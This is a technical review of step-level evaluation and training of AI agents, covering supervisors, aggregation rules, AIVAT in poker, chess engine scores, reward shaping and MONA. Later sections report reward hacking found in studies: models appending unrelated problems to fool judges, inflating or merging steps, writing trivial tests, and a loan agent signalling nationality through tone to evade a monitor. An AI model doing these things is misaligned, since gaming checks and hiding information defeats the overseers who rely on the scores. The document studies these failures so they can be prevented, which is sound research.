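A model's agreement with the others about where an error occurred also did not reliably predict how well it could repair the error. GPT-6 Astra chose the other models' most common step on 87% of the runs, the highest rate of any model. A benchmark that used the majority's choice as its label would therefore have ranked it first, but it came eighth in causal repair.

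### Judging before the outcome

Canale and Soulis also tested models as live supervisors. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor is given the run so far and either lets the worker proceed or replaces the action. It can intervene only once and isn't told whether the run will fail. The researchers mixed the 62 failures with 25 runs that would have succeeded without intervention, and deducted 5 points for each intervention.

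Of the five supervisors, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with publicly available weights, had the highest net scores, at +29.1 and +27.5 points per run. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest, at +18.1. Four of the supervisors had also diagnosed the same 62 failures after the fact, so their scores on the two tasks can be compared directly. The scores below leave out the penalty for intervening.

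| Model | Causal repair after the run | Causal repair during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol had a significant gap between explaining a failure, where it was among the better models, and preventing one, where it was the weakest. It intervened in all 62 failing runs and only three of the 25 successful ones, so the problem was probably when and how it intervened. In 40% of the failing runs, it intervened earlier than the step it chose after the fact. Across all the failing runs, 81% of its interventions made the worker read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The worker could then read the right document and still make the same mistake later, when the supervisor had no intervention left.

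A supervisor could have told successes from failures by the worker's style, since most of the successful runs came from the strongest worker and none of the failures did. To check this, Canale and Soulis gave four of the supervisors six more successful runs by the weaker workers. Supervisors judging by style would have raised more false alarms on the weaker workers' successful runs than on the strongest worker's. They intervened in 8% of the weaker workers' successful runs and 18% of the strongest worker's, so style doesn't explain their scores.

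Only one of the four models in this test shows a clear gap between explaining failures and preventing them. All the runs also come from one simulated shop, and one worker produced 41 of the 62 failures. Testing a supervisor live is a better way to choose one than relying on how well it explains past failures.

### Repair and cause

A successful repair shows that a particular action at a particular point helps this worker succeed, but it doesn't prove that the original action at that point caused the failure. Canale and Soulis give the example of a worker that skips the shop's policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 could save the run, and so could issuing the right refund at step 40.

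The replaced action may not have been a mistake. Suppose an agent wrongly tells a customer that the return period is over, then answers a question about opening hours. Replacing that second answer with rechecking the shop's return policy might save the run, even though the answer did no harm.

A failed repair also doesn't rule out the step as a cause of the failure, because the run may contain a second, independent mistake. For five of the 62 failures, none of the 13 models produced a successful repair. In runs with at least three kinds of error in the final result, the average causal repair was only +13.4 points.

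An operator can rescue a run with any repair that works, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure still has to find out why the worker skipped the policy at step 5, even if correcting the refund at step 40 would rescue this run just as well.

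## Combining step scores into a verdict on a run or an agent

An evaluator who has scored every step often still needs a single number to choose between two runs or compare two agents. The rule for combining the scores can determine which one ranks higher. Suppose an evaluator estimates the probability that each step in two mathematical solutions is correct. Run A has three steps, scored 0.95, 0.45 and 0.95. Run B has five steps, each scored 0.75.

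| Rule | Run A | Run B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.35 | 3.75 | B |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.75 | A |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.24 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.74 | 0.75 | B |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.75 | B |
| Share of steps above 0.5 | 67% | 100% | B |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.75 | A |

The geometric mean is the nth root of the product, where n is the number of steps.

### Matching the rule to the score

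If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Run B has a lower product because it has more steps that could be wrong.

If each step is scored without regard to the earlier ones, the product of the scores is right only when errors are independent. Suppose all five steps of run B depend on the same doubtful reading of the problem. Then they are probably all right or all wrong, and the chance that the whole run is correct is close to 0.75 instead of 0.24. The minimum score is the highest estimate the scores allow, because a run can't be more likely to be flawless than its weakest step is to be correct.

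The minimum also suits compliance scores, where one serious breach makes the run unacceptable however good the other steps were. Some training methods assign credit by the minimum too. However, noise in the scores lowers the minimum more in longer runs, so they look worse even when their steps are equally good. If every step's true score is 0.80 and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, the lowest score averages 0.68 in a run of five steps and 0.58 in a run of fifty.

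The sum is the right way to combine changes in value. In the refund run, they add up to +0.40, which is the outcome minus the starting value. Adding up probabilities of correctness, as in the table, mostly measures the length of a run.

When the step scores are values, the last one is enough to judge the run. After the four steps of the refund run, the chances of success were 0.75, 0.25, 0.65 and 1. The run succeeded, but the product of these values is 0.12 and their minimum is 0.25, because both rules still count the wrong message after the agent has corrected it. Zhang and colleagues, who compared process reward models trained on three kinds of labels, make the same argument about labels from continuations. Choosing answers by the last score gave better results than using the product or the minimum when the models were trained on those labels, but worse results when they were trained on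 human labels or a language model's judgements. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had already found a similar pattern. But the last value in a finished run is a prediction of whether the answer is right, so a verdict based on it makes no direct use of the other step scores.

The mean step score and the share of good steps ignore the order of the steps and their consequences. They make sense when the steps are separate pieces of work, such as sorting 50 unrelated messages. When steps depend on each other, these measures can give a higher score to an agent that gives up before it has made many mistakes.

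Developers use most of these rules. *TrajSelector* (2025) takes the mean, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) takes the product for models trained to classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for models that output other scores. The choice often makes little difference when selecting among answers to one problem. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used the last score and the product to choose the best of eight answers. With one answer-writing model, average accuracy was 40.7% for the last score and 40.6% for the product. With another, it was 24.7% for the last score and 23.7% for the product. *Grounding the Score* (2026) tried five rules on models that reason about images. The geometric mean was usually best or nearly best, but the share of correct steps and the position of the first error gave similar results. Answers to one problem probably have similar lengths,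 which hides much of the difference between the rules, but agents that work in different styles are harder to compare.

### Splitting and merging steps

The mean also depends on how the evaluator divides the run into steps, even when the solution stays the same. If the evaluator splits the doubtful middle step of run A into two and each half gets 0.45, the mean falls from 0.78 to 0.70, and run A drops below run B. If the evaluator instead splits the last step into four parts that each get 0.95, the mean rises to 0.87.

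Splitting a step doesn't change the run's product if the new scores multiply to the old one. A step with a 0.45 chance of being correct might split into two halves with chances of about 0.67 each. The product for the run is still 0.41, but the mean rises to 0.81 and the minimum rises from 0.45 to 0.67.

The sum of changes in value also stays the same when steps are merged. Merging the wrong message and its correction in the refund run gives one step with a change of −0.50 + 0.40 = −0.10. The total is still +0.40, but the mean rises from 0.10 to 0.13 because the run now has three steps instead of four. This matters for agents with tools, because one agent may send three tool calls in a single message and another may send them in three messages. An evaluator who compares their means needs to use the same rule to divide both agents' runs into steps, and should choose it before seeing the scores.

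### Removing luck from the outcome

To judge an agent, an evaluator usually averages the outcomes of many runs. Value estimates can remove some of the luck from that average. In the refund run, getting an answer from the order database was luck that raised the estimated value by 0.05, so the corrected outcome is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. A timeout would have lowered the estimated value by 0.20, so if the run had still succeeded, the corrected outcome would have been 1 + 0.20 = 1.20. A corrected outcome can exceed 1 because it is not a probability, and it is useful only as part of an average.

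The correction works even if the value estimates are wrong. Let U be any function that assigns a number to each state, chosen before the runs take place. After each random event, the evaluator calculates

C = U(s′) − E[U(s′) | s, a]

where s′ is the state that actually followed and the expectation covers all the states that could have followed. The average of C over the possible events is E[U(s′) | s, a] − E[U(s′) | s, a] = 0, whatever numbers U contains. Subtracting C from the outcome therefore leaves the expected outcome unchanged. Statisticians call such a term a control variate.

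Suppose the evaluator has the values backwards and assigns 0.30 to the state after an answer and 0.90 to the state after a time-out. The database answers with probability 0.8, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.42. C is −0.12 after an answer and +0.48 after a time-out, and its average is

0.8 × (−0.12) + 0.2 × 0.48 = 0

The corrected outcomes still have the right average, but they are noisier. Their variance is

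Var(G − C) = Var(G) + Var(C) − 2 Cov(G, C)

Among runs that send the query, 70% succeed, so the variance of the outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Using the correct values reduces it to 0.20. Using the backwards values raises it to 0.32, so the evaluator would need about 50% more runs for the same precision. Scaling C by the best possible constant multiplies the original variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between C and the outcome. The evaluator would need a correlation of about 0.95 to get the same precision from a tenth as many runs.

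Even the correct values save only 5% here, because most of the remaining variation comes from the agent's own choices. If the evaluator knows the probabilities of those choices, it can correct for them in the same way. The agent sends the query half the time, and doing so has an advantage of +0.10, so the corrected outcome becomes 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. If the other three changes also came entirely from the agent's random choices, subtracting them gives 0.85 + 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.60, the value of the starting state. With exact values, every run would give 0.60, so one run would be enough to measure the agent. But the result would no longer reflect the good and bad decisions within the run, so an evaluator judging this particular run should subtract only the luck that came from the environment.

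### AIVAT in poker

Poker involves so much luck that even a long match may not show who is better. In one match, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, a huge margin by professional standards, but the result was only borderline statistically significant. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) uses this match to motivate a method that corrects for three kinds of luck.

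AIVAT corrects for luck in the cards, as an earlier method, MIVAT, did. If a player gets a strong hand, AIVAT subtracts the estimated value of that luck. It also corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. Good poker players have to randomise, for example by bluffing only some of the time, so a bluff may fail just because it came at a bad moment.

The remaining correction uses the fact that opponents can't see a player's private cards, so they would have acted the same way whatever those cards were. AIVAT therefore averages the result over all the hands the player could have held, weighting each by how likely the player was to hold it and act the same way with it.

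Burch and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed value function, then tested it on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em between copies of one program. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so the last column follows from the squares of the standard deviations.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed |
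|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT with averaging over private cards | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

The value function came from a heavily simplified version of the game that couldn't distinguish most card situations. A rough estimate was therefore enough to cut the number of hands needed by 90%, and the reduction was almost as large against a much stronger opponent.

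In a tiny version of poker, where nearly exact values were available, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8% when the program played itself and by 75% when it played an opponent that called or raised at random. Adding corrections for the random opponent's choices increased the standard deviation from 1.44 chips to 1.78. The values were for games between two strong players, so they fitted the random player badly.

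### Judging DeepStack and Pluribus

*DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that played 44,852 hands of two-player poker against 33 professionals. By chip count, it won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. AIVAT's estimate was 486, so the program had been slightly lucky. The chip count was just over four standard deviations from zero, and the AIVAT estimate was more than 20. Using the values DeepStack calculates as it plays, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, which is equivalent to playing about 44 times as many hands. This made it possible to judge matches against individual players. Of the 11 professionals who completed 3,000 hands, DeepStack beat ten by a statistically significant margin.

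The AIVAT correction turned a measured loss into an estimated win for Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), Pluribus played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. By chip count, it lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. After the correction, it was winning 48, with a standard error of 25. The two figures are consistent, because the uncorrected loss is well within two of its standard errors of a win of 48. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, notes that top professionals commonly lose money over 10,000 hands through bad luck alone.

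The 95% confidence interval for the corrected result is about −1 to 97, so this experiment alone is only moderate evidence that Pluribus was better. In a separate experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. To reduce the noise further, Brown and Sandholm replayed every hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted its result from the human's.

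The researchers couldn't usefully apply AIVAT to the individual professionals because nobody knew how likely each player was to choose each action. They instead used a weaker correction for the players' cards and tied part of the players' pay to the adjusted results.

### What the correction needs

AIVAT's guarantee depends on knowing the probabilities of the random events it corrects for. These are known exactly for a deck of cards but not for a shop's database. Suppose an evaluator believes that the order database answers 90% of the time, when the real figure is 80%. Even with the correct state values, C is then +0.025 after an answer and −0.225 after a time-out. Its average is −0.025, so subtracting it makes the agent's success rate look 2.5 percentage points too high, an error that more runs won't remove.

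Correcting for the agent's own choices requires the probability of every step it might have taken. A poker program has a short list of bets, but a language model can write far too many messages to list. The evaluator can instead sample several alternative messages from the model in the same state and subtract their average estimated value from that of the message sent. The difference averages zero because all the messages come from the same distribution. The agent doesn't have to send the alternatives, so this also works when the real action is irreversible.

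The evaluator must also fix the value function before seeing the data. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) fitted a value function to the hands that Pluribus and the professionals had played, making the corrected results as uniform as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, with small standard errors. They can't all have won, because one player's winnings are the others' losses. By fitting other value functions, Kim and Sandholm could "prove" both that each player had won and that the same player had lost, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰. The proof of unbiasedness assumes that U stays the same across the random events being averaged over, so it doesn't apply when U is fitted to the events that happened.

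Even a value function properly trained on hands other than those being evaluated can be too inaccurate to help. Kim and Sandholm trained one on limited data, and using it gave Pluribus's result a standard error of 99, compared with 88 from counting chips. Giving less weight to hands where the value function was uncertain reduced the standard error to 75, which means about 27% fewer hands would be needed to match the precision of counting chips. This weighting can bias the result if the uncertain hands tend to have better or worse results than the others, although Kim and Sandholm estimated the bias here at only 3 thousandths of a big blind.

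### Scoring chess moves against an engine

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and nobody knows the probabilities with which a human player chooses moves, so AIVAT has nothing to subtract. Game results still give little information about a player. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, points out that a professional might consider 50 games a busy year. If each game contains 30 moves worth judging, that year provides 1,500 decisions to evaluate but only 50 results.

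The usual way to score a chess player's decisions is to measure how much worse each move is than a chess engine's choice, according to the engine's evaluation. Engines express their evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If the engine's preferred move leads to +50 centipawns for the player and the move played leads to +20, the loss is 30. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko describe averaging these losses over the world championship matches of 14 champions. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss.

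The size of the loss depends on the engine. Ten programs searching to the same depth gave one position from a 1914 game scores ranging from −35 to +20 centipawns. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* objects that the measure shows how far a player is from the engine rather than the player's errors, and that an engine trained on some players' games may favour their style. Guid and Bratko agree that the scores are relative to the engine, but found that the rankings were fairly stable. Four engines all ranked Capablanca above Max Euwe, and Euwe above Wilhelm Steinitz, at every search depth. Even engines weaker than the champions produced sensible rankings. Players with similar scores could change places, as Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov did when a stronger engine replaced the original one.

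Agreement between engines can't reveal a bias they share, such as the one created by the difficulty of the positions. Capablanca tended to steer games into simple positions, where anyone makes fewer mistakes. ChessBase's *The quality of play at the Candidates* acknowledges this problem and prints an estimate of complexity beside each player's score. An engine's evaluation doesn't measure how difficult a position is for people. According to *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), human results can consistently favour one side in positions an engine rates as equal.

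Losses also depend on how decided the game already is. Giving up one pawn's worth of advantage in an equal position may lose the game, but a player who is nine pawns ahead will probably still win. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, found in more than 150,000 games that average losses grew steadily as the evaluation moved away from zero, and were larger for the player who was behind. To compensate, they used a logarithmic scale that replaces an advantage of x pawns with ln(1 + x). A fall from +1 to 0 then counts as 0.69, and a fall from +9 to +8 as 0.11. Another solution is to convert centipawns into an expected result. *LLM CHESS* (2025), which tests language models at chess, uses thresholds from the website Lichess and calls a move a blunder if it lowers the estimated chance of winning by 30 percentage points.

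Regan and Haworth also tried to account for the choices available in each position. They had an engine evaluate up to 50 legal moves, then fitted a model of how often players of a given strength choose each one. If there are only two moves and one is half a pawn worse on the adjusted scale, then under the model a strong player rated 2400 chooses the better move about 83% of the time and an amateur rated 1600 about 75%. A single move therefore reveals little about skill, but the average over thousands of moves tracked players' official ratings closely. The model can also predict the average loss for a player of known strength in the same positions, which is a fairer comparison than the raw average. It doesn't fully capture difficulty, because two positions with identical evaluations can differ in how hard the best move is to find.

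None of these adjustments gives the engine-based score AIVAT's guarantee of being unbiased. AIVAT keeps the actual result and subtracts terms that average zero, so errors in the value function cancel over many hands. The chess score uses only the engine's evaluations and leaves out the result. If an engine underrates a certain kind of sacrifice, a player who uses it well loses points every time, and analysing more games doesn't remove the error. Burch and colleagues note that players can't improve their apparent performance by adapting their play to the method if its estimate is unbiased. Under the engine-based score, a chess player can do so by avoiding complicated positions, and a customer-service agent scored by its average step could do so by passing every difficult refund to a member of staff.

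## Training an agent on step scores

Developers use step scores as training rewards as well as measurements. A reward has to be accurate for every run that training might lead to, not just for the runs an agent happens to produce, which is all that measurement requires. This is because training reinforces whatever behaviour the score overrates. The agent can then learn to get a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want, which is usually called reward hacking.

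Training can make a rare scoring error common. Suppose a judge gives ordinary answers 0.8 but gives 1.0 to any answer in one odd format, right or wrong. If the agent uses that format once in 10,000 answers, a test on 3,400 solutions, the size of ProcessBench, will probably contain no example of it. The developer then trains the agent on this score with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.02. As in the derivation of progress advantage, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(score/β). The extra 0.2 multiplies the odds of the odd format by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so that policy uses the format 69% of the time.

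### Potential-based shaping

One kind of step reward is safe in a precise sense, whatever numbers it contains. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start with any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. For a step from s to s′, training adds the reward

F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to whatever reward the environment gives. (With a discount factor γ, the first term becomes γΦ(s′).) Over a run that ends in state s_end, the intermediate potentials cancel, as the intermediate values did in the refund run, and the added rewards sum to

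Φ(s_end) − Φ(s₁)

If every final state has a potential of zero, the return of the run changes from G to G − Φ(s₁). The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy stays the same. Likewise, all the action values in any later state s fall by Φ(s), so the advantages don't change.

The potential of final states has to be zero because an agent could otherwise earn a bonus by stopping in a promising state. A natural choice for the other states is the value V(s). The sum of the environment's reward and the added reward is then the temporal-difference error, so the agent gets feedback at every step instead of only at the end. A badly chosen potential can slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best.

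Small departures from this form can ruin it. Suppose a developer tries to encourage progress by rewarding every rise in the chance of success and ignoring every fall. In the refund run, the agent's correction raised the chance from 0.25 to 0.65, which would earn 0.40 points. An agent can then repeatedly tell the customer that the return period is over and correct itself. If each round takes the chance from 0.65 to 0.25 and back, ten rounds earn 4 points, while a correct refund earns 1. Similarly, a robot that earns points for moving towards a door and loses none for moving away can collect points by walking in circles.

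With a potential, the rewards around any loop add up to zero, because the agent returns to the number it started from. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in earlier shaping schemes to rewards without this property. They also proved that any change other than adding potential-based rewards or rescaling the original reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

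Most step scores used to train language models are not differences in potential. If a judge gives each correct step 0.9, a correct step that achieves nothing still adds 0.9 to the total. The proof also assumes that the agent maximises the sum of all its remaining rewards, but some methods credit each step only with its own reward. Because shaping preserves the best policy, cheating is still optimal after shaping if it earns the highest outcome reward.

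### Three ways to exploit a learned judge

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained judges of mathematical solutions without using the correct answers. They had a language model check each solution 16 times, then used a majority vote on each step to choose one check as training data. They then used the judges' verdicts to reward a 7-billion-parameter model. Trained with the best judge, the model solved an average of 47.4% of the problems in six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for correct final answers.

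Rewards from the judge that was best at finding errors produced a less accurate model than rewards from a slightly weaker judge. The best judge gave only its verdicts and had an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench, and the model trained on its rewards reached 44.1% accuracy. The other judge explained each verdict before giving it and had an F1 of 65.7, but the model trained on its rewards reached 47.4%.

Even the better judge needed restrictions, and without them training failed in three ways. With no rule about answer format, the model learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. The judge assessed the appended solution and gave full marks. With both step judges, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Training with a judge that gave one verdict on the whole solution also collapsed, at about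 training step 400, so the weakness is not limited to step judges. Rahman and colleagues fixed it by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

The next failure appeared when the reward included the step labels directly:

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (final verdict)

During training, the model began to split simple operations into many small steps, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39. If two steps are wrong in both versions, the share of correct steps rises from 89% to 95% even though the mathematics hasn't improved. Longer solutions also made the judge less accurate, because it marked few of their steps as wrong.

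A third formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so a correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1. The model learned to put its whole solution into one step, which could earn 1. A single correct step would also have earned the full share under the previous formula, but there the model learned to do the opposite. A developer therefore can't reliably predict the exploit from the formula, and should watch the number of steps during training.

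Majority voting also failed as a reward. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 solutions, accuracy rose at first but collapsed after 150 training steps, because the model had learned to write the same wrong answer every time. Majority votes had worked well for labelling, where the voters were not being trained to agree.

### Crediting the weakest step

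*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes crediting each step in training with the lowest score among that step and all later ones. Reinforcement learning normally uses the sum of those scores, so each extra step with a positive score raises the total. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the first step's credit is 2.0 under the sum and 0.2 under the minimum.

| Credit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
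| Sum of this score and later ones | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Minimum of this score and later ones | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Under the sum, the flawed second step gets more credit than the sound third one. Adding five padding steps at the end, each scored 0.9, would raise the first step's credit from 2.0 to 6.5. The minimum would stay at 0.2, so the padding would add no credit.

Using the minimum step score doesn't remove the incentive to write everything as one step, because each additional step is another chance to receive a low score by mistake. The minimum also doesn't help when the judge reads the wrong problem and gives every step a high score.

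DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model gives related reasons for not using process reward models in training: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, their correctness is hard to judge, and a learned scorer encourages reward hacking and then needs retraining. According to Zhang, R1 instead learned from rewards for correct final answers.

### Comparing actions from the same state

GRPO gives every step in a run equal credit. To improve on this, much recent work on agents with tools compares steps across several runs of the same task. The usual tests are ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks that allows up to 50 steps, and WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must find a product, select the right options and buy it.

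GiGPO looks for steps in different runs at which the agent received the same observation. As *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the method then calculates

step credit = (return after this step − group average) / group standard deviation

and adds this, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the credit that GRPO gives the whole run. Suppose four runs of the refund task reach the same point. Two query the order database and succeed. Two answer from memory, and one of these succeeds. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. On average, answering from memory gets −0.58 and querying gets +0.58, which is the right order. But the lucky answer from memory gets exactly as much credit as the queries, because each return is a single continuation.

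This noise can seriously harm training when there are few runs. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* reports that methods like GiGPO can give rare, lucky actions far too much credit, and that training then oscillates in its late stages. Suppose eight runs pass through a state where every action leads to success 10% of the time. Seven runs take the usual action and fail, and one takes an unusual action and succeeds by luck. The unusual action gets a credit of +2.65 and the usual action gets −0.38 in each of the other runs, although both are equally good. The paper's remedy, ECPO, calibrates step credit before each update.

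Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, reduce the step credit in each state according to how much of it is likely to be noise. Their coefficient is, in essence,

(variance in returns due to the choice of action) / (total variance in returns)

Before the order query in the refund run, the agent chooses equally often between two actions with success probabilities of 0.70 and 0.50, so the choice contributes a variance of 0.01. The outcome has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The coefficient is the ratio of these variances, about 0.04, so an estimate based on a single return should shrink to about 4% of its size, even though the decision changes the chance of success by 20 percentage points.

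GACA, the method that the paper on granularity-adaptive credit introduces, mixes step credit and run credit according to how surprising the agent's message was. It divides the average negative log-probability of the message's tokens by the average for the run, which gives a number c, and sets

weight on step credit = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

The local comparison gets a weight of 0.75 for a message of average surprise and 1 for a message twice as surprising. The rest of the weight goes to the run's credit. This assumes that an agent unsure what to do probably has options that differ in value, which makes a local comparison more useful. The assumption can fail because a model can be uncertain about wording while every version of the message does the same thing.

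With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the different mixtures gave these success rates.

| Credit used in training | Success |
|---|---|
| Run credit only | 85.9% |
| Step credit only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.1% |
| GACA | 96.9% |
| GACA with each run's weights shuffled among its steps | 88.5% |

Step credit alone did no better than run credit alone, so the benefit came from combining them. The advantage over a fixed mixture is less certain because GACA's figure comes from one training run, at the checkpoint that scored highest on a validation set of 128 tasks. On a set that size, 3.8 points is about five tasks. The same run scored 92.2% halfway through training.

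### Asking a general judge

Training methods that compare the outcomes of different runs get no signal from a task when every run fails. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), every run failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks in the first round of training. The paper's method, DM-PRM, gets its step scores from a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For each step, the model estimates the probability that the step made progress towards completing the task. The model was not trained on step labels for these environments. DM-PRM subtracts the task's average score from each step's score, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the result to the credit from another training method.

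They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without this addition. The table gives success rates, and the ALFWorld tasks were set in rooms that did not appear in training. The GraphGPO method compares runs using a graph of the states they visited.

| Training method | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.6% | 66.1% |
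| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The gain over GRPO is large and appeared in all three pairs of ALFWorld training runs. The gains over methods that already give step credit are smaller and don't extend to every kind of task. With GiGPO in familiar rooms, success on two-object tasks fell from 81.1% to 67.8%. The experiments also cover only one small model and two environments.

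The judge's input includes whether the run succeeded, so its step scores could have simply reflected the outcome. Fan and colleagues found little sign of this on ALFWorld. The kind of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, and actions without effect scored the same in successful and failed runs.

The agent did much worse when a simple rule replaced the judge. The rule gave 0 to steps that were invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 to all others. The agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds, it succeeded in 5.2% of the tasks in new rooms, compared with 26.4% for plain GRPO. Each figure comes from a single training run, but it is fairly clear from the rise in idle actions why the success rate was so low.

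On WebShop, the judge's sensible scores gave the agent the wrong incentive. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the judge rightly gives most purchases low scores, while searches score well. Comparing every step with the same average therefore teaches the agent to browse more and buy less, although it can't succeed without buying. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. A developer can detect the problem before training by checking whether the actions needed to finish a task score below average.

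An agent can also supply the step scores itself. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a search agent periodically summarises its work and cites the earlier turns that mattered. An agent rewarded for citations could cite everything, so the method checks them against other runs of the same task. In a successful run, a cited turn gets the largest bonus if at least two successful runs cite a similar turn and no failed run does. If a failed run also cites one, the turn gets no bonus. On a set of 83 difficult search questions, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 8.5 and 5.6 points with two sizes of model, which is a difference of only about seven and five questions.

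### The case for supervising process

The methods so far use step scores to improve outcomes. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation, wanted to use step scores instead of outcomes. In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), they distinguish systems trained on final results from systems whose steps people can understand and supervise. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed or fail.

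They give two reasons for supervising process. The first is that some important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, produce no usable outcomes, so a system trained only on outcomes can't learn them well. The second is safety. An outcome measure records whether results seem good, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to produce good results. If people understand what each part of a system does and why, they don't have to rely on that measure.

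Training an agent on step scores requires someone to divide a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. For a literature review, these might be clarifying the question, searching for studies, checking each study's methods and summarising those that pass. A business adviser trained this way would learn to recommend decisions that look good to a well-informed supervisor before the results are known, whereas one trained on outcomes would learn from profits.

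Ought also gives the strongest practical reason to doubt that process-based systems will last. A developer can almost always improve a system on any one metric by training all its parts together for that metric, but the parts then no longer have separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing began with structured systems and moved to end-to-end training because it worked better. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that better process-based systems, and perhaps transparency laws, will reduce the pressure to make the same move in other fields.

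Scoring steps is not enough to get the safety benefit. Rahman and colleagues trained a model on rewards from a judge of reasoning, and it still learned to cheat. An agent can also use one approved step to make cheating easier at a later step, even if every step looks acceptable by itself.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, at Google DeepMind, developed a training method aimed at cheating that takes several steps. They call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent chooses its action a in state s to maximise

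r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards

A MONA agent maximises only

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the consequences. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer thinks each step is a good idea. Training never credits earlier steps with later rewards, so an agent that earns +0.40 for correcting a mistake gets no credit for having made it. This also removes the incentive to repeatedly make and correct mistakes.

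Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which cheating takes more than one step, and gave both kinds of agent the same rewards.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the reward for passing also reinforced writing easy tests, so the agent learned to write trivial tests and poor code. Its measured reward was high, but its score on good hidden tests was low. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

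The second agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the ordinary agent learned to signal it through tone, describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent's did not, and it scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

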